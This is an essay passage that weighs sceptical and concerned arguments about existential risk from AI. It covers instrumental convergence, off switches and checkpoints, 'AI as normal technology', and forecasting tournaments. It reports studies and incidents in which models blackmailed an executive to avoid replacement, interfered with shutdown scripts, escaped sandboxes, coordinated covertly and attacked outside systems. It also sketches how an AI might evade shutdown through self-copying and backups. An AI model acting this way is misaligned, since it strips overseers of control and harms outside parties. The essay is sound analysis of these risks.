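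In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this falls well short of what the argument for existential risk needs. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still consider it not nearly worth permanently subjugating humanity.

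Thorstad also objects to the counting. Suppose the designers replace the single off state with a large region he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move between harmless activities, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine others, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 90 shuffles out of 99, and by the same reasoning we should expect most agents to go there and stay. A defender might reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states amount to being switched off. Thorstad can accept that, but then we can predict little about what an agent will do by counting states. We would have to know what it values, and training does not choose those values by random shuffling.

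The bank example is less convincing, because only Thorstad's other values keep him out of the bank, and the question at issue is whether an AI will have values like his. He offers some evidence from a case Russell imagined, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model does not take instructions as literally as King Midas's god did. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting by itself, since developers train models to give answers like that one.

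Errors in simpler systems are a reason for caution. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a 2022 experiment with a video game in which an AI earned its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed the coin. Trying to get the coin and trying to reach the end had produced identical behaviour in training, so the AI had not learned which one its makers meant. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but notes that the examples involve simple systems with narrow training. A model trained on nearly everything people have written has far fewer ways to misunderstand such a goal. That seems right, though it is less clear that such training makes a model pursue the right goal.

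Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He proves that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most goals, but also that this is often not enough to predict what an agent will choose. If a thief can steal the key to either a bank or a laboratory, neither option gives her more power overall, and we can't predict her choice without knowing what she wants. A key to every building in the city would be at least as good as either, whatever she wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument from instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, it is a fairly poor guide to today's systems, though a better one to the superintelligence that Winfield doubts anyone will build.

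All of this assumes that the system consistently pursues goals, and a trained system may not. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that essentially no AI was autonomous, because developers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without any regard to the objective. Tarsney similarly describes language models as not very agent-like by themselves. But he says developers can build them into agents that plan, act and adjust, and he expects developers to do so because such agents can replace human labour. Companies now sell agents of this kind. These agents may still have a mix of habits and no single aim, in which case the model of a score-maximising robot would describe them badly.

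### What tests of models have found

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test language models for the behaviour that Russell derived theoretically. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the main experiment, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models did not attempt blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and their goals did not conflict with the firm's. Explicit instructions against blackmail reduced Claude's rate to 37 per cent.

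Anthropic admitted that the scenario was contrived. It had put the damaging secret in plain view and left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, and the company knew of no such case in ordinary use. The models may also have recognised that the scenario was fictional. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks the stakes are real, so that tests make it look safer than it is. It could also mean that what the model writes about its situation is a poor guide to what it "believes".

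The other study comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous abilities in AI. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) later covered more models and reported interference rates of up to 97 per cent, even with instructions not to interfere. The rates varied greatly with the wording and position of those instructions.

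Some readers took results like these as confirmation of the theory. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* lists them as signs of instrumental goals "emerging in current systems". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had a more mundane explanation for Palisade's early results. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction had priority. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when enthusiastic scientists relied on anecdotes and read too much into their animals' behaviour.

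The duller explanation probably accounts for much of Palisade's result, but it is not entirely comforting. Russell's robot has no desire to survive either, and disables its switch only because it has a task to finish. A model that resists shutdown because it gives too much weight to its maths problems is doing roughly what he described. The rewritten prompt showed that a clear sentence can fix the fault in these models, which supports LeCun's view that such problems are easy to correct once people notice them. Neither experiment shows a model seeking the kind of power Thorstad asks about. Both used models from 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

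The blackmail also reveals a gap in the argument about evolution. LeCun and Zador are right that AI never went through natural selection, but language models learn from the writing of people, who did, and that writing is full of threats, rivalry and the fear of death. A model could pick up something like a survival instinct by imitation, without anyone choosing to build it in.

### Whether the fear can be tested

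In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, respond to Yudkowsky and Soares, who had cited the blackmail, among other incidents, as a sign that AI systems have alien drives. Mechanize's founders reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all too human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day but hardly anyone catches a system plotting to kill us. If Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly model may only be pretending, the founders answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. They also argue that if a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, nobody can test it in time.

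Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their models, and its stated aim is to automate all work. The essay opens by acknowledging that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. Mechanize would lose business if governments slowed AI down, but that doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

Its strongest argument is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children and produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect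 trained values to be closer to the intended ones than the comparison with evolution suggests. It doesn't show that they will be close enough, since children brought up strictly sometimes learn only how to behave in front of their parents.

A critic who signs as S.K. went through the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. answers its main point by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and its good behaviour is little evidence of how a system that could succeed would behave. S.K. is also not reassured by the idea that the drives are human ones, since humans have committed genocide.

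How much a clean record is worth depends on how likely we would have been to catch a system with dangerous goals. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has such goals. If testing and everyday use would expose a dangerous model 95 per cent of the time, a clean record should lower her estimate to

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 0.048

or about 5 per cent. If they would expose it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls no further than 44 per cent. The biscuits reassure us because poisoners are rare to begin with and because we know a lot about colleagues. We know much less about AI systems, but so far they have not been good at hiding what they do. In Anthropic's experiment, models often wrote out their reasons for the blackmail before they sent it. While that lasts, Mechanize is entitled to count good behaviour as evidence about the models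 people use now. That evidence will be worth less for a model that knows when it is being tested and keeps its reasons to itself.

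## Switching it off, and the chances to intervene earlier

Even an AI whose reasoning is hidden has to run on somebody's computer. Winfield's last condition for a catastrophe is that we fail to switch the AI off, and many sceptics doubt that we could fail at something so easy. Some of them mean a literal off switch. Others expect people to have several chances to intervene long before they need one, or think society will adopt AI too slowly for any machine to gain enough power to do irreparable harm.

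### The off switch

At a conference in Stockholm in 2016, someone asked Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, about Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Schmidt replied that neither man was a computer scientist. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* quotes him as asking, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then imagined people racing to switch off every computer while the AI moved from one to the next, but he called this a movie scenario that the present state of the world did not support.

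We can work out who would win that race. Suppose every copy of the AI makes b new copies an hour, and people find and switch off a share d of all the copies each hour. The number of copies then changes every hour by a factor of

(1 + b)(1 − d)

so people win only if d is greater than b/(1 + b). If each copy makes one more every hour, people have to find more than half of the copies every hour. Starting from ten copies, people who find 60 per cent an hour need about eleven hours to get rid of the AI. If they find only 40 per cent, there are about 800 copies after a day. And if nobody notices for the first twelve hours, they start with about 41,000 copies instead of ten.

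Schmidt was right in 2016, when no AI could have started such a race. The best models still need costly chips, mostly in data centres whose owners track who uses them, so an escaping AI would have few places to run. That protection weakens as ordinary computers become able to run capable models, which is why Adelstein became less optimistic.

How soon people notice also depends on how fast the AI works. Scientific American quotes Yudkowsky's calculation that a brain running a million times as fast as ours, which he considers physically possible, would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Nobody has shown that such a machine is likely, but a much smaller advantage would matter. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do ten working weeks of thinking while its operators are away for eight hours.

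Business Insider also mentions a "big red button" that researchers at DeepMind had designed to keep people in control of machines. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford described it in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagined a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. Whenever it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may then learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors even in fine weather. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to adjust some learning methods so that interruptions would not distort what the machine learned, which also removes one reason for it to avoid them. Their proof covers particular learning methods and does not automatically extend to language models. Still, DeepMind was treating the off switch as a research problem in the same year that Schmidt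 took it for granted.

Schmidt later changed his mind. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people* reported that in 2023 he called AI an "existential risk", though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was thinking mainly of people misusing it. By December 2024 he was also worried about the AI systems themselves. Confino (2024) quotes him in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He wanted someone to be ready to unplug it, and people to make sure that the AI could not counteract them.

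This is sensible advice, but self-improvement is a poor signal for when to act because it can arrive gradually. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research, and the company has not shut Claude down. Schmidt would presumably say he meant something more dramatic, but unless he specifies how much more, the person responsible for switching the system off will not know when to do it.

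In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker granted that anyone can imagine an evil, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off or tamper with. He thought the remedy was simple: "Don't build one." He also thought an AI that wanted power would be helpless without human cooperation, and quoted Ramez Naam on all the factories, materials and energy it would need. He recalled that in the film *2001* the astronaut Dave disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver, but the example is less comforting than he makes it sound, because HAL has already killed everyone else on board.

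Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend "Don't build one", but they disagree with Pinker about how hard that advice is to follow. Pinker thinks engineers would have to go out of their way to make such a machine, because they develop technology in small steps, test it and keep adjusting it. He wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced that aim. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies will build the machine while trying to build something useful, and will not know what they have until it is too late. So the advice will help only if the builders can recognise a dangerous machine while building it.

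### Checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that the signs of a rogue superintelligence would be hard to miss. All four are AI researchers, three at Canadian universities and Blaise Agüera y Arcas at Google. They consider extinction by such an AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They want some research on it to continue but do not think it should be a global priority.

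They start from how one species causes the extinction of another. It competes for the same resources, hunts the other, or changes the environment until the other cannot live in it. Superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. When plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

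Richards and colleagues then ask whether AI could do any of the same things to us. They argue that it does not compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity, chips and buildings. It could manage without us only if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and construction. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive, as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen. It could hunt us only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to hand those over. We also control its effect on the climate, since "data centers do not build themselves". They call each of these steps a natural checkpoint, at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

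The argument makes sudden extinction much harder to imagine. An AI that killed everyone this year would soon be without electricity, because robots are still too clumsy to keep power plants running, and a clever AI would predict this.

But an AI could need people and still control them. Cotton planters in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, but this dependence gave those people very little power. An AI that needed engineers for another thirty years might keep them alive, well paid and unable to replace it. If it could also direct them to build the robots that would eventually do their work, its dependence would only delay the danger. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building or deploying things for it, and answer that we should teach people to resist manipulation and develop software to detect it, as we do with fraudulent email.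 These measures are useful, but fraudulent email still deceives people fairly often.

The other difficulty is that perhaps nobody will treat a checkpoint as a chance to intervene. For example, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 as they expanded their data centres, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). People approved all of this spending, but they were deciding whether a building would pay for itself, not whether humanity should go further. An automated economy could arrive in a similar way, through separate decisions to build profitable warehouses.

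Swoboda and colleagues turn the reasoning of Schmidt, Pinker and Richards into a formal argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, letting it have weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
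3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

They conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Most risk researchers would agree, and the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause was an attempt to use a checkpoint. But to show that the risk is negligible, a sceptic needs the further premise that people almost certainly will make the right decisions.

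Swoboda and colleagues doubt every checkpoint after superintelligence exists, because they think people who rely on these checkpoints underestimate the machine. It could earn money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into networks. It would also expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare by making backups, becoming essential to power grids and banks, or threatening damage if anyone tried.

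This is a good reply to Schmidt, but it depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. A machine defined as far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking can be expected to win a contest of those skills. The reply is much weaker for a machine that is brilliant at some of them and mediocre at others, and such machines will probably come first. An automated economy may also come before superintelligence, in which case people would pass that checkpoint while they were still better planners than the machines.

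They find the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine at all, more promising. It works if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone capable of building it agrees to stop. Neither is certain. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. They also point out that no leading company joined the 2023 pause, and reason that if companies would not stop when profits were still small, we have no good grounds to expect them to stop when the stakes are highest.

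### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for expecting people to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that will change society over decades and that people can stay in charge of without drastic new policies or a scientific breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. Unlike Richards, they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely.

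Narayanan and Kapoor separate two steps that other writers treat as one. More capable AI may gain more power, meaning the ability to change the world around it, and AI with enough power may escape control. They say risk researchers have mostly given up on preventing the first step and so try to give powerful machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable machines from becoming powerful.

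Most of the methods they suggest come from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires. Its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong, as a lift stops when its cable breaks. Simple, reliable programs can monitor more capable but less reliable ones. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to start approving everything without checking or to lose business to someone less careful.

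They think people will have time to put all this in place because adoption is slow. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One program for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

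Figures from 2026 mostly support them on adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) that 40 per cent of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

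Narayanan and Kapoor are less clearly right about what AI can do. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people already perform close to the limit at both. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. The prediction may still hold, since people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test for that reason. But if the canvassers had been close to the limit, AI should not have been able to raise nearly three times as much.

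### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about catastrophe

The essay gives no probability for catastrophe, although people sometimes cite it as if it called existential risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and cannot be certain of it. They exclude military AI from the analysis and call it an area of concern. They also accept that an accident with a system controlling almost every consumer device could be catastrophic, which they see as a reason to prevent any company from having so much power.

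They call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether its true size is zero but could find out by further observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course already determined whether it would hit, and better measurements later showed that it would miss. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and further observation cannot remove it.

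The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. YR4 was speculative in this sense when its estimated chance of impact was 2 per cent, and astronomers responded by observing it with their best telescopes. Research may be able to clarify the risk from AI in the same way, though this may be harder because a model can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

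Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for doubting that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. The first is that a misaligned system would fail long before anybody trusted it with important decisions. If a robot told to get paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The second reason applies to a machine that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. They call this a problem for engineers, who can look inside the machine and use other AI systems to catch it. If a system got past them anyway, strong cybersecurity and other defences in the outside world would still limit the harm.

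Critics have attacked both the slow timetable and the conclusions about safety. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), posted on LessWrong, attributes much of the essay's popularity to wishful thinking, which may be true but doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a more substantial case in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He objected, among other things, that professionals don't wait for their institutions' approval to use AI, since doctors and lawyers were already asking chatbots for advice at work.

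Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does little to prevent misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they say that an attacker can cause harm without first going through slow organisational change. They expect trouble for poorly defended targets such as schools, hospitals and power grids. Their remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more carefully, and governments could pay experts to find security faults before criminals do. They think that restricting the models would delay attackers by only a few months, since freely available models are about that far behind the best ones.

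Their disagreement with risk researchers was partly about timing. In June 2025 *Prospect* contrasted the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years and may lose control of the resulting systems. That November the two groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do practically everything people can, and that AI with such abilities would not be normal at all if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should not yet let AI make important decisions or control critical systems.

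Anyone who cites *AI as Normal Technology* against existential risk therefore has to add a claim about timing that its defenders no longer make without qualification. They had warned about something similar in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, when interest in the essay jumped after many people found GPT-5 disappointing. They thought the jump was strange because their thesis did not depend on how good any one model was.

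### The price of stopping

Suppose people do notice a danger and have a working switch. Whether they use it depends on what it costs. If shutting a system down costs C and a disaster would cost L, it is worth shutting down whenever the probability of disaster is above

p = C/L

If the shutdown would cost $10 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify the shutdown. But the shutdown cost, C, grows as people come to rely on the system. If it reached $200 billion because hospitals and banks depended on the system, the chance of the same disaster would have to be at least 20 per cent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Most of the world recovered within days, but ministers still would not have wanted to cause that disruption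 deliberately because a machine was behaving oddly.

The company that owns the switch pays the whole cost of stopping, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. If its own share of the trillion-dollar loss is $50 billion, a shutdown that costs it $10 billion is worth it only when disaster is at least 20 per cent likely. Competition increases the cost, because rivals will take the customers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

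Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to the bottom on safety, and give steamboats, meat-packing and mining as examples. They think governments know how to deal with this by inspecting companies and making them pay for the harm they do. Among makers of driverless cars, the careful Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. But they admit that social media went differently. Everybody knows whose car hit someone, but researchers still argue about what harm social media has done, and regulators were slow to act. Liability may work well for AI accidents that resemble a car crash, but only if the company and the courts survive the accident.

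### Noticing and stopping in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised and reached other people's systems, providing real cases against which to test these arguments. The table compares when each incident happened with when the developer identified or disclosed it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified or disclosed it | What the developer did afterwards |
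|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Identified its own agents on 20 July | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| OpenAI's agents probed American government websites | Summer | Disclosed in late September | Paused training of its latest models |
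| An OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | Disclosed by 25 September | Stopped that training run |

Anthropic's tests were meant to stay inside simulated networks, but somebody had set them up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them, so the attack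 was a means to an end, as instrumental convergence would predict.

These cases partly support Schmidt, because people did notice the problems and turn systems off. OpenAI described its two-week pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI went further and stopped most training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked this to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to the government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned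 to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

The model was shelved, as Narayanan and Kapoor said the robot that steals paper clips would be. This also suggests that Swoboda and colleagues were too pessimistic when they inferred from events in 2023 that companies would not stop. Adelstein's scenario, in which a near miss frightens people into shutting AI down, now looks somewhat more believable. But his argument requires a lasting shutdown, and these pauses were only partial and most ended within weeks.

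The Hugging Face attack also exposes a gap in Schmidt's question. The victims were the first to report it, on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, people knew about the attack, but the company that could turn the right computers off did not know they were its own. OpenAI found this out a week after the attack ended. That is quick by the standards of cybersecurity, where intruders often go unnoticed for months, but it would be a very long time in Schmidt's race to the last computer.

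The incidents raise a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it and much less from progress in the laboratory, which is why slow adoption reassures them. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and the incident of 20 September during training, so neither required a hospital or bank to adopt anything first. Their practical advice holds up better. Isolating agents properly and giving them access only to what they need would have prevented both incidents, although the companies already knew this advice and had tried to follow it.

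Developers do not always redesign a model that behaves badly in a test. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it carried out a complete attack on simulated targets that nobody had asked it to touch. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September with the filters on. That may have been reasonable, but it made public safety depend on the filters, because the underlying model was more inclined to go beyond its instructions than its predecessor.

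None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the developers were able to stop the runs they knew about. A sceptic can say that people learn to control a new technology through failures like these, which are small enough to survive. The reply is that the agents reached the outside world even though everyone involved was trying to isolate them, and these agents were far from the machine Winfield describes. We can also count only the incidents that somebody found. Four known incidents suggest one undiscovered incident if developers find 80 per cent of such cases, and sixteen if they find 20 per cent.

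Whether the pauses last will depend on competitors as well as on safety. On 30 September, during OpenAI's pause, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access to it at first. OpenAI has said it will resume training once it is confident in its additional safeguards. Like Anthropic, it has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but no law yet requires it to wait until the evaluators are confident too before resuming.

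## Superforecasters' low estimates, and how small a risk can be ignored

Estimates like Carlsmith's and Adelstein's depend on judgement for nearly everything, including whether people would stop a dangerous AI in time. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore asked superforecasters, who have a good record of forecasting, about the risk. As a group they think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction this century, and their figures are the best numerical evidence on the sceptics' side.

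### The tournament of 2022

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could revise them, and the institute offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It could not reward anyone for being right about 2100, so on long-range questions it rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' forecasts.

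The table gives the median forecasts for AI, which Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute. "Extinction" here means that AI reduces the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
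| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about one in 260, roughly an eighth of the experts' figure. But it is about five times the chance they gave to extinction by nuclear war, and nearly ninety times the chance they gave to natural causes such as asteroids. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' answers therefore don't support a sceptic's claim that the risk is negligible.

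The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they were unsure when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225 per cent for extinction by 2100. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate was 1 per cent for extinction by 2100 and 3 per cent for extinction by 2200. The experts' figures on the same assumption were 6 and 7 per cent.

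The two groups were meant to learn from each other and agree on good predictions, but "they didn't", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. In the published results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since they faced no embarrassment from being proved wrong about 2100. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

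### Sceptics and concerned forecasters together

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for concern. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks both groups read, argued on a forum and talked in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

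The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments had begun to respond to AI. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

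Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about how soon after that AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

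The sceptics favoured Winfield's argument that many separate things would have to go wrong. One concerned participant answered, like Soares, that survival also requires many things to go right. This disagreement reflected a more general difference in where the two groups started. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

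The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within that time, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. So most of the sceptics forecast that the danger would come late, and several did not find even their low estimates for this century reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

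The project's definition of existential catastrophe also kept the estimates down. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent therefore excludes any permanent loss of control that people survive in reasonable comfort, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe.

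The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair. The sceptics said demonstrations would move them more than theory would. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of demonstration they had in mind, although the agents broke into the company during a test and did not show that they could survive by themselves.

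### How far to trust the forecasts

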